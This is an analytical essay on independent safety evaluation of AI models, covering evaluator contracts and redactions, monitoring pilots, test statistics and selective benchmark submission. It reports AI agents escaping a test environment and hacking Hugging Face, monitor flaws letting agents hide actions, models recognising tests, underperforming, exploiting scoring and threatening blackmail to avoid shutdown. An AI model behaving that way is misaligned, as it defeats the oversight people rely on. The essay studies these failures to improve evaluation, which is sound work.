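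Suppose a developer automatically monitors 60% of its AI agents' actions. That figure would be useful to a rival, who could learn how much monitoring the developer thinks it can do without, and to a hacker, who could learn that 40% of actions go unmonitored. It would also give a regulator evidence that a misbehaving agent could easily escape notice. Such overlaps between sensitive information and safety evidence can lead to arguments and redactions, a person with knowledge of past dealings with the labs told Reuters (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, 2026).

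An embarrassing fact isn't necessarily a trade secret. If customers learn that a model failed a safety test, the developer can lose their business, but its rivals may not learn any useful technique. Assessors can seldom use this argument to justify publishing, because a non-disclosure agreement can also cover information that isn't a trade secret.

The law's exceptions are narrow. The US act lets people disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report a suspected violation of law, and a model may be dangerous even if no law has been broken. A California law in force since January 2026 protects some employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities or to certain people inside the company, but it doesn't list outside assessors among those to whom employees can report with protection.

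### What the contracts allowed

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's agreements with assessors. Under one excerpt, assessors either keep the right to use their results for research or get it back from OpenAI through a licence, but either way they need OpenAI's written approval before they publish anything. The outputs of unreleased models are confidential. Another excerpt makes the terms of the agreement confidential too, so an assessor would need permission even to tell readers what it had agreed to leave out.

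A third excerpt is less restrictive. It lets non-commercial researchers publish results from the publicly available version of a model without approval, and most confidentiality duties end after two years, except for trade secrets. But the public version normally has its safeguards switched on, so an assessor who found a danger in a helpful-only version before launch might be unable to reproduce it there. If the assessor has to wait two years to publish the warning, hardly anyone may still be using the model.

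OpenAI said it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. In June 2026, METR (2026) noted at the top of its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, that the company's communications and legal team had required that it review and approve the post. Lawyers can check a post for confidential information, but it is less clear why a communications team should have to approve an independent evaluation.

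METR had obtained more openness about redactions elsewhere. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It stated that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Readers still had to trust METR's judgement of what was important, but they knew that METR had considered the question.

An assessor may also soften a report without being told to. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research investigate. According to Reuters, the investigation took six days instead of the planned two, and the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on their last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report. The two groups also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity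 and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but said the report had lost nothing else important to their conclusions.

They also acknowledged that they did not want to deter developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents, and that this influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. Editorial control would not have removed that pressure, because the developer could still refuse to invite them next time.

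### The September pledges and the October talks

In September, Dario Amodei said outside evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI agreed that assessors should have "editorial independence".

An open letter published on 18 September, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), set out what such promises should mean in practice. It called for full editorial control, narrower non-disclosure agreements and direct access to company boards. Under its terms, developers could ask for redactions only to protect intellectual property, privacy, customers' data, security or public safety, and only for a limited time. The letter also asked for evaluators to be protected against retaliation, including lawsuits, over unflattering conclusions. More than 200 researchers eventually signed, including the Nobel laureate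 Geoffrey Hinton. Some signatories run assessment organisations and would benefit from better terms, but those who rely on the assessments would benefit too.

The letter doesn't settle the hardest cases, since the 60% figure could count as intellectual property. Its time limit would help, because a redaction that expires after six months protects a temporary commercial advantage and still lets the public eventually learn how well the monitor worked. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 30 September 2026) proposed that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims and report publicly on them. If the developer publishes its list of claims in advance, readers can notice when a report leaves one out.

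The companies appear to have been much less generous in private. Two people with knowledge of the talks told Reuters that, as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to rivals. One of the two people said the measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. By 8 October, the talks between Anthropic and some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

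Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that the account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. For new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports. That falls short of Amodei's pledge, because the right to approve reports is a form of editorial control. OpenAI said that it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports, that it redacts confidential information as standard practice, and that evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions.

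Reuters relies on anonymous sources for its account of the talks, but it also saw a contract that could bar an assessor from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. OpenAI's own excerpts from 2025 contain similar terms. So it is quite plausible that both companies began the talks by asking for the control they already had.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

During these talks, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October. OpenAI told AFP that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". AFP's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* reported that the allegations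 included work involving an outside evaluation organisation.

The three published a joint letter on 8 October describing what OpenAI had told them. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had dismissed him for the way he communicated with METR. He said the company gave him no details and put nothing in writing, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety groups and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

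*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Wang, by contrast, said OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had received access for recruiting work and that the IT department had not removed it when she asked. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the joint letter adds that she accidentally clicked on a sensitive email and then told an executive. The three also denied leaking concerns about the Astra model to the news site The Information, and said they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives.

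OpenAI denied punishing anyone for speaking out. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI told NPR each of the three fired employees had broken its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. An internal memo said the company "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations. METR declined to comment.

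OpenAI has not published the evidence, and the former employees can only report what it told them, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Both accounts could be partly true if the company never made clear what its staff were allowed to tell METR. The letter, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, asked for clear rules on working with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". Mowshowitz acknowledges that legal and ethical duties may prevent OpenAI from explaining itself fully.

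The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November, so this didn't happen, at least in the short run. But the dismissals could still harm assessments by making employees cautious. An engineer who doesn't know which answer might get her fired will probably give an assessor the shortest one, and readers of the final report won't know what she left out.

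### The METR and Redwood pilot and Apollo's terms

On 22 October, METR and Redwood published a summary of a pilot at OpenAI. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the pilot's terms. Between 21 July and 11 August, one researcher from each group tested the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. The researchers could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff, but OpenAI had them accompanied on site and gave them devices that stayed on the premises.

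OpenAI received a 61-page report. The two groups had agreed to publish only a broad summary and to let OpenAI redact sensitive information from it. They could not independently disclose those redactions. OpenAI told them it had fixed the problems affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

It can be reasonable to publish a short report and keep a longer one private, because a detailed account of how to evade a monitor would help attackers. The ban on disclosing redactions is harder to defend, because revealing that OpenAI had removed a figure from the summary would not have helped anyone attack the monitor. The ban also seems inconsistent with OpenAI's statement to Reuters, nine days before the summary appeared, that evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions, though the pilot's terms may predate that policy. METR and Redwood said they expected greater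 transparency in future.

Apollo's November agreement with OpenAI is better in this respect. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) uses the term "meta-transparency" for Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work. The table compares the two arrangements. Apollo's terms come from its statements, quoted by Mowshowitz, and from UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays TechCrunch's reporting.

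| Term | METR and Redwood pilot | Apollo agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and time | Two researchers, three weeks | Six researchers, four months |
| Interviews | Some technical staff | Staff chosen by OpenAI; Apollo may suggest names |
| Publication | A broad summary of a 61-page report | Two reports with methods, conclusions and limitations |
| Grounds for redaction | Sensitive information | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
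| Disclosure of redactions | Not independently | Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

Apollo also agreed not to publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer says somebody switched off a monitor for two weeks in March. If the logs confirm this, Apollo has independent evidence. If Apollo can't get the logs, it needs OpenAI's attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

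The rule protects OpenAI from false rumours, and an engineer may well have misunderstood what happened. But the company decides whether to confirm evidence against itself. An honest assessor could end up publishing that it "could not assess" a claim it privately has good reason to doubt.

OpenAI may also withhold information from Apollo for security reasons, to protect intellectual property or because providing it isn't technically feasible. It promised not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo would find this promise hard to enforce, since almost any unfavourable internal number could plausibly count as intellectual property.

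The other November agreements raise the same questions to different degrees. METR may set its own priorities, but only within the training run and access it agreed on with OpenAI. Goodfire will publish what it learns as the project goes on, but its private advice to OpenAI matters more to the arrangement than its public reports.

### What a reader can infer from a missing number

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, the monitor discussed earlier reads 60% of agent activity, and the developer has that figure removed from a public report. Before reading the report, a relying party thinks coverage is equally likely to be 95% or 60%. Developers with 60% coverage ask for the figure's removal 80% of the time. Developers with 95% coverage ask 30% of the time, to keep the figure from rivals.

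If the report says that the developer removed a coverage figure, the chance that coverage is low is

0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.3) = 73%

If the report says nothing, the reader can't tell a removed figure from one that the assessor never measured. Suppose assessors measure coverage in half of their reviews. Then 90% of reports on weakly monitored developers contain no figure (the 50% without a measurement, plus 80% of the rest), compared with 65% for well-monitored ones. The chance of low coverage is now

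0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.65) = 58%

| What the report contains | Chance that coverage is low |
|---|---|
| The 60% figure | 100% |
| A note that the developer removed a coverage figure | 73% |
| No figure and no note | 58% |
| Nothing yet (before reading) | 50% |

So a hidden removal takes away most of the warning, and a less careful reader may be misled even more. If an editor changes "the monitor covers 60% of agent activity" to "the monitor covers agent activity", many people will assume the monitor covers all activity and treat an accurate finding as a broader clearance than it was.

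Disclosing removals also discourages them, because a company with 95% coverage has little reason to remove the figure if readers will then suspect the worst. If such companies asked for removal only 10% of the time, a disclosed removal would raise the chance that a company's coverage was low to 89%. If removals were hidden, companies with high coverage would feel much less pressure to publish.

An assessor can often protect a secret and still warn the reader. It could replace a figure of 60% with "between half and three quarters", which is less useful to a rival and nearly as informative to a regulator. Under Apollo's terms, it could perhaps also write that the missing figure was one reason for its concern.

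### Terms of service and safe harbour

Most outside researchers accept the developer's terms of service when they open an account rather than negotiating a contract, and those terms may forbid the test itself. OpenAI's terms, for example, prohibit bypassing its safety measures, but researchers have to attempt this to find out whether the measures work. The developer can close the account, which ends the study before there are any findings to publish. The image-generation company Midjourney suspended the artist Reid Southen's account after he showed that its model could reproduce scenes from films.

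*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers make two promises to good-faith researchers. A developer would promise not to sue researchers who follow its disclosure rules (a legal safe harbour) and to protect them from losing their accounts (a technical safe harbour). The paper suggested that universities or other trusted bodies could vet applicants, since a developer would find it awkward to choose its own critics. It also suggested that researchers should be able to appeal against suspensions.

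The technical promise probably matters more, because developers rarely sue researchers but can suspend an account in seconds, often automatically. In October 2024, the Librarian of Congress refused to exempt AI safety research from a US copyright rule against bypassing digital locks. The Copyright Office had advised that the researchers' problems came mainly from the platforms' control over accounts, which an exemption wouldn't have changed.

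Developers have only partly adopted the idea. OpenAI extended its legal promise to cover academic research on model safety, and Cohere allowed stress tests of its interface. In January 2026, HackerOne introduced a standard Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, under which participating companies promise to waive conflicting terms of service and not to take legal action. It covers only the participating companies' own systems. Permission to test also does not always include permission to publish. Anthropic's paid jailbreak programme, for example, has secrecy terms.

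Developers reasonably worry that under a broad safe harbour, a company copying a model's answers could claim to be doing research, and that a jailbreak published before they have fixed it could help criminals. Registered accounts and a fixed period for repairs deal with most of this. The period should end on a set date even if the developer hasn't finished, because otherwise a developer could block publication by repairing slowly.

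### OpenAI's rights in the FrontierMath problems

Disputes can also arise over the test items. In November 2024, the research organisation Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of difficult, mostly unpublished mathematics problems to which more than 60 mathematicians contributed. The following month, OpenAI said that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, compared with at most 2% for earlier models. Epoch disclosed around the same time that OpenAI had supported the project.

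In January 2025, Epoch explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the math problems in Epoch's FrontierMath benchmark. OpenAI could see the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to a holdout set of 50. Some of the contributing mathematicians hadn't known about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, wrote that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. OpenAI's promise not to train its models on the problems was only verbal.

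There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke this promise. In April 2025, Epoch tested the released version of o3 and got a score of about 10%, compared with OpenAI's 25%. Several differences between the tests could explain the gap. The released model differed from the one OpenAI had tested, OpenAI had probably used more computing power, and the two sets of problems weren't the same. OpenAI's ownership didn't stop Epoch from publishing this result, or scores for competitors' models.

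The holdout set offers some protection, because a model trained on the other solutions should do worse on the 50 hidden problems. But with only 50 problems, chance can move the score of a model with a true success rate of 25% by 12 percentage points either way. The comparison would reveal heavy training on the shared solutions but could miss an unfair advantage of 10 points. It would be safer for the assessor to own the problems, license a sample to the sponsor with a written ban on training, and have the right to name the sponsor from the start.

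## Clearances that claim more than the tests show

An assessor's clearance can mislead even when the assessor owns its test items, publishes freely and works with an honest developer. In the biological-weapons example, its questions might measure textbook knowledge rather than the model's ability to help a novice. It might ask 300 good questions, which could be too few to represent the millions the model will answer. It might test the model just before release, after the developer's own staff have used it for months. Even if the assessor avoids these problems and reports only that the model gave no useful help with pathogens, readers might conclude that the model is safe in general.

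These four causes need different remedies. Asking more questions doesn't help if the questions measure the wrong thing, and wording the report carefully doesn't help if the harm came before the test.

### Tests that measure the wrong thing

A model that refuses every question about suicide would get a perfect score on a test that counts refusals, but would fail a user in crisis. Anthropic used this example in a research paper on safety evaluations, which Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* dates to 13 November 2026. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that the company recommends measuring both how often a model goes along with harmful requests and how often it rejects harmless ones. Scores can also change with the order of the answer options. When Anthropic calls a model "safer than its predecessor",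 it means the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built".

Researchers can check what a benchmark measures by editing its questions. Relabelling the answer options should not change a model's answers, while reversing the meaning of a question usually should. But Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, show that these checks can go wrong without any sign in the published numbers. They ran the checks on two small open models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, and recorded the mistakes they found in their own software. The five benchmarks were TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), BBQ (social bias), ToxiGen (hate speech), CrowS-Pairs (stereotypes) and XSTest (refusal of harmless requests).

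| Failure | What happened in the study |
|---|---|
| Edits that never reach the model | The software relabelled the answer options, but the scoring program built its own copy of each question. On TruthfulQA and BBQ, none of these edits had any effect. |
| Unreadable answers | A program that searched Qwen's written answers to TruthfulQA for the chosen option could read only 44% of them. It marked the rest wrong. |
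| Scoring that breaks the benchmark's rules | Mistral scored 99% on CrowS-Pairs, apparently near-perfect fairness. The software had counted the stereotyped sentence as the right answer, so the model almost always preferred the stereotype. |
| Wrong margins of error | The software sampled original and edited questions separately, which lost the link between the two versions of each question. |
| A score with two opposite meanings | Qwen's answers on BBQ did not change when the study swapped demographic groups. The model might have been fair, or the test might not have worked, since Qwen got 34% right where guessing would get 33%. |

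One of the scoring mistakes arose during a repair. The new software determined whether a model classified a sentence as toxic by comparing the probabilities of two answer words, but it searched for them only among the model's 50 most likely words. Usually neither was there, so the software defaulted to the more common answer. Cosmetic edits then seemed to have no effect, as they should in a good benchmark. Li and colleagues noticed the problem only when they inspected the raw probabilities.

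A result had to pass six checks to be called confirmed, and none of the ten combinations of model and benchmark did. Three were unsuitable for the method, three relied on scoring programs that nobody had validated, and two failed a numerical check. The other two, both on TruthfulQA, passed all four checks in operation. The remaining two checks were still only proposals, so no combination could have been confirmed, and the lack of confirmed results is not evidence about the quality of the benchmarks.

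The study is also small, with 200 questions per benchmark and one prompt template, and its evidence on margins of error comes partly from a third model that the team had dropped. So it shows that such mistakes happen and can produce publishable numbers, but not how often professional assessors make them. Li and colleagues ask assessors to publish a log of the errors they found and how much each one changed the result. This would take little effort and would let readers distinguish assessors that found and fixed their mistakes from those that never checked for any.

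### How little a clean sample rules out

Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer in a share *p* of uses, and an assessor runs *n* independent tests. Each test comes out clean with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance that all of them do is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

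*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

After 300 clean runs, the failure rate could still be as high as about 1% at 95% confidence, a result statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate were higher than that, 300 runs would all be clean less than 5% of the time. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but 300 clean runs aren't enough to show that.

| Clean runs | Highest failure rate left open | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
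|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

Outside assessors would struggle to reach the lower rows. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that they often share a single connection to the model, which limits how fast they can send queries, and that they soon hit its usage caps.

A small sample of test runs can miss a rare but serious failure. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* describes how Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs in the summer of 2026 and found three cases, or about one in 47,000, in which its models had reached real systems. An assessor who had picked 300 of those runs at random would have had a 99.4% chance of missing all three.

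Even this rate depends on which runs are counted. Mowshowitz writes in *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things* that all 141,006 runs had open internet access, while SC Media reports only that this many runs were reviewed. If a tenth of the runs could reach the internet, the failure rate among those would be ten times higher.

In practice, the 1% bound is usually too low. The formula assumes independent runs, but an assessor may reach 300 runs by trying 30 prompts ten times each. If a model's behaviour depends mainly on the prompt, that is closer to 30 tests than to 300, and the bound rises to about 10%. The bound also doubles if the program that grades the answers misses half of the dangerous ones.

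Users also do things that testers didn't. Anthropic warns that people extract harmful information by escalating gradually, and that a model that handles the first message well may fail by the fifth. Suppose 5% of uses are long conversations, and the model fails in 40% of those and never otherwise. The overall failure rate is then 2%, or 20,000 failures in a million uses. That is twice the 1% bound, and testing 300 single questions would never reveal it. Attackers can also keep trying. Someone who succeeds 1% of the time has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts.

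The bias can go the other way, because an assessor who chooses difficult prompts will see more failures than ordinary customers do. But a hard test still misses whatever its designers didn't think of. The testing company Gray Swan reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra exploited flaws in the scoring of its tasks only 0.8% of the time, the lowest rate of any model it tested, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. Even if Gray Swan had drawn the test's 25 scenarios at random from real work, there would be a 28% chance that they left out a kind of situation that makes up 5% of that work, and running the same scenarios more often would not reduce that chance.

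### Tests that come too late

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. The time available for testing has also shrunk. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, said independent evaluators used to have about five weeks with an unreleased model (Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026)). Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators now often get 10 to 14 days' notice.

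Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) describes a problem that more testing time at the end would not solve. Apollo argues that some of the worst dangers arise while the developer is still using a model internally, when the model might, for example, try to corrupt its successor. Many risks also depend on the controls around a model, such as whether monitoring covers every place it runs, so testing the model alone can't assess them. Apollo adds that models may recognise when they are being tested. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) made a similar case twenty months earlier and pointed out that even storing a powerful model creates a risk of theft.

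Apollo's main example is the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without guardrails and a more capable unreleased model. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, the models escaped from their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosted the answers to the test. They got out through a previously unknown flaw in a server that supplied software packages to the test machines. Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, SC Media reported. OpenAI disclosed its models' role on 21 July, ten days after the attack began.

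Apollo concludes that tests of the final model could not have caught this. That is clearly right for the unreleased model, which had no final version yet. It is less clear for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose public version went live on 9 July, two days before the attack, according to Callahan in the trade publication Forkast. Apollo had assessed Sol for OpenAI, but a clearance for public use would not have covered a version without guardrails running in OpenAI's own test environment. For Sol, the intrusion supports Apollo's point about controls better than its point about timing.

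It is harder to say whether earlier access would have prevented the intrusion. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports that many researchers, including Apollo's, believe outsiders working permanently inside the company could have prevented it. Apollo has an interest in this answer because it wants to do embedded evaluation.

An outsider who tested early versions might have warned OpenAI that the models tended to break out, but the company apparently had such warnings already. Mowshowitz writes that its models had regularly broken out of their test environments and that people had repeatedly told the company to expect an incident like this. Helen Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, called it an open secret that AI developers had long expected one. An outsider also might not have found a software flaw that nobody knew about.

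An embedded evaluator could most plausibly have helped by supervising the test. According to Mowshowitz, nobody meaningfully supervised it, and the model was loose for more than a week before OpenAI noticed. Someone reading the logs each day might have cut that to a day or two. Earlier access would therefore probably have limited the damage, but it could have prevented the intrusion only if the evaluator had been able to stop the test or persuade someone else to.

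Outside testers can also cause such incidents. In a separate case, the company Irregular supplied OpenAI with a test environment that was supposed to be isolated but could reach the internet. The name of a fictional target happened to match a real domain, and the model attacked the real site. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that earlier testing, tighter isolation and monitoring all help, but that it is hard to contain something much smarter than the people who built the container.

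### What a clean alignment test supports

Developers also use tests to judge whether a model is aligned, meaning that it pursues the goals its developers intended. The warning by Redwood's Alex Mallen about results outside the tested settings implies that a clean result supports a claim about the model's behaviour in the tested settings, but not the broader claim that the model is aligned. This follows if customers and staff use the model in settings that testers did not examine, and if nobody can yet show that good behaviour in tests carries over to those settings.

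Testers choose their test settings, and real use differs from them to varying degrees. Testers can keep the difference small by copying real tasks closely, but it grows as systems become more complicated. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, told NPR that each step from a model to a whole system to several interacting agents adds sources of variation.

At least one developer largely shares critics' doubts about whether good behaviour in tests carries over to real use. According to Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 risk report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, which would weaken behavioural tests as evidence of alignment. Anthropic is trying to make its tests more realistic but says its ways of measuring whether models recognise them are imperfect.

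The best defense of testing comes from Conrad Stosz of Transluce, who says evaluation results are still among the industry's best evidence about safety. Mallen himself finds some of that evidence fairly strong. So the argument refutes an unqualified claim of alignment, but not a claim limited to particular conditions. It is less clear how often developers make the unqualified claim, since Anthropic hedges in its report.

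Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out what else a developer would need to show about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the alignment or control of itself or its successors. The developer should be able to say that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests found no tendency towards it, that the model never attempted it during internal use, and that monitors would detect reasoning that led to it. Test results are direct evidence for only the second claim. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI will examine all four, so its reports may show how much the other evidence adds.

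Tests for dangerous abilities have a similar limit. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that evaluations can set a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper one. If a model completes a hacking task once, it has the ability. If it fails, the cause may be a bad prompt, a missing tool or too little time, so even hundreds of failures do not rule out the ability.

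Readers can also make too much of a dangerous result. In May 2025, Anthropic researchers got a model to threaten to expose a fictional user's affair if he shut it down. They had set out to produce blackmail and kept closing off the model's other options, but most news coverage did not emphasise this, according to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*. Aengus Lynch, who led the study, defended the shocking demonstration as a way to educate people about the risks. It showed that blackmail was possible, but provided very little evidence of how often a model would attempt it in ordinary use.

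### How readers stretch an accurate report

METR and Redwood's pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring system clearly limited its assessment to the system as it existed on and before 21 July. The two groups found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. They also identified a potential way for OpenAI's coding agents to bypass security restrictions and act with their users' full permissions.

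OpenAI gave a more reassuring account. It claimed to have patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, though the two groups had not verified this. It also said publicly that the findings had "helped strengthen safeguards as we expanded the system".

Both statements may be true, and the broadcaster Channel NewsAsia published them alongside the assessors' caveats. But someone who read only OpenAI's version would probably conclude that the monitoring now works, which the review doesn't show. The patches fix vulnerabilities that two researchers found in three weeks, and OpenAI promised them only where production safeguards were affected. Attackers or the agents themselves might find others. The review also doesn't cover anything OpenAI added to the system after 21 July.

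A single word can mislead in the same way. Callahan wrote that the US government had "cleared" GPT-5.6 for public rollout on 26 June, under a voluntary framework for testing models before release. Early access only gives officials a chance to test a model, and readers can't tell from the word "cleared" which uses officials examined or what they found. Many readers would still take it to mean that officials had found the model safe.

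OpenAI uses the similarly vague phrase "deep access" for its November assessments. UA.News reports that Apollo's access covers agreed claims, specific models and set periods. OpenAI's phrase may still be fair, but anyone relying on the eventual reports needs to know those limits to tell what the reports cover.

### What a bounded clearance must state

A bounded clearance includes its limits, so readers can't easily apply it to things nobody tested. The example below is for an invented model that answers students' questions about biology.

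| Item | What the clearance states |
|---|---|
| Version | Version 3.2, with the safeguards and tools in use on 1 November |
| Use | Answering students' biology questions in English on one website |
| Access | Queries only, for 15 working days; no view of the model's internals or training |
| Result | No dangerous answers to 300 single questions; the failure rate on such questions could be as high as about 1% |
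| Untested risks | Long conversations, other languages, retrained copies, hacking, use by the developer's own staff |
| Expiry | After six months, or sooner if a listed change occurs |

The description of the version tested has to cover the safeguards and tools as well as the model. In the Hugging Face intrusion, a version of Sol without guardrails did things that OpenAI would never have permitted in the public product. The result should appear next to the description of the assessor's access, because 300 clean answers are weaker evidence if the assessor couldn't tell whether the model was hiding something.

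An assessor can list what it left out for lack of time or access, even though nobody can list every untested risk. Apollo has agreed to do something like this at OpenAI, where its reports will include the questions it could not assess, according to a statement that Mowshowitz quotes. If a developer objects that such a list tells attackers where to look, the assessor can use broad categories such as "other languages". These give away little, and an attacker would probably try them anyway.

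The expiry clause needs both a date and a list of events. The UK AI Security Institute suggests new tests when a model surpasses the previous best on general benchmarks, when outside advances let users get more out of it, and when the developer makes a significant change to the system, such as adding web search, allowing longer inputs or letting customers retrain the model. Developers will know when they change their own system, but they may not notice when someone else publishes software that makes the model more capable. A fixed date limits how long a clearance can stay in force after a change that everyone missed.

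An assessor must also be able to withdraw a clearance if it finds a fault in its own test. SC Media's commentary recommends keeping a record of every test, much as software teams record which version ran, its configuration and who approved it. Irregular traced its customers' public disclosures to the same problem in one evaluation scenario. With good records, an assessor in that position can withdraw only the clearances that relied on the faulty scenario.

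## Developers and systems that shape their own results

A developer or a model can influence what an assessor sees, so the result can be misleading even when the assessor asks good questions and counts the answers correctly. A developer can submit only the best of several versions, train a model on the test questions, or supply a different model from the one it sells. A model can also distort a result without being instructed to, by behaving better when it recognises a test, doing worse than it could, or cheating on the task.

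An assessor needs to know whether the developer or the model distorted a result, because contracts and penalties can deter a developer but not a model. If a developer trains a model to hide an ability, the developer is responsible even though the model does the hiding. It also matters whether the result overstates or understates the model's ability. Cheating usually makes a model look more capable than it is, which can cause a false alarm, while hiding an ability can lead to a false clearance.

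### Picking the best of several versions

Suppose a developer has ten versions of a model that would all average 70 on a safety test where higher scores mean safer answers. Each measured score includes a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, so about two thirds of scores fall between 68 and 72. The developer tests all ten versions and publishes only the highest score.

Let *F*(*x*) be the chance that one version's error is below *x*. The chance that all ten errors are below *x* is then *F*(*x*)¹⁰. This equals one half when *F*(*x*) is 0.933. If the errors follow a bell curve, *x* is then 1.5 standard deviations, or 3 points. So the best score is more than 3 points too high half the time, and 3.1 points too high on average. The last column of the table assumes the assessor clears any model that scores 73 or more.

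| Versions tested | Average error in the best score | Chance that at least one version passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 7% |
| 2 | 1.1 points | 13% |
| 10 | 3.1 points | 50% |
| 27 | 4.0 points | 85% |

Nobody has falsified a measurement, and a reader who sees only the published score has no reason to doubt it. On a new test, the chosen version would again average 70, because the luck behind its high score doesn't carry over. If the versions really differ, the winner's lead is partly real, and its score overstates its true level by less.

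### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of selective submission comes from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a website that ranks models by popularity, not safety. A user enters a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena converts the votes into scores, and a 100-point lead means users are expected to prefer the higher-ranked model about 64% of the time.

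Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They also collected contests from the site in early 2025 to identify models that developers were testing in private. Meta had tested 27 private versions shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and Google had tested 10. They found 16 more from Meta on a separate leaderboard for models that process images. Developers could withdraw a private version without publishing its score. Singh and colleagues found no private versions from academic labs, and suspected that only some providers knew about the option.

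They also submitted two copies of the same small model without telling Arena that the copies were identical. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped. It was right that chance can explain the gap, but a developer that can withdraw the lower score benefits from that chance, so the overlap doesn't refute the criticism.

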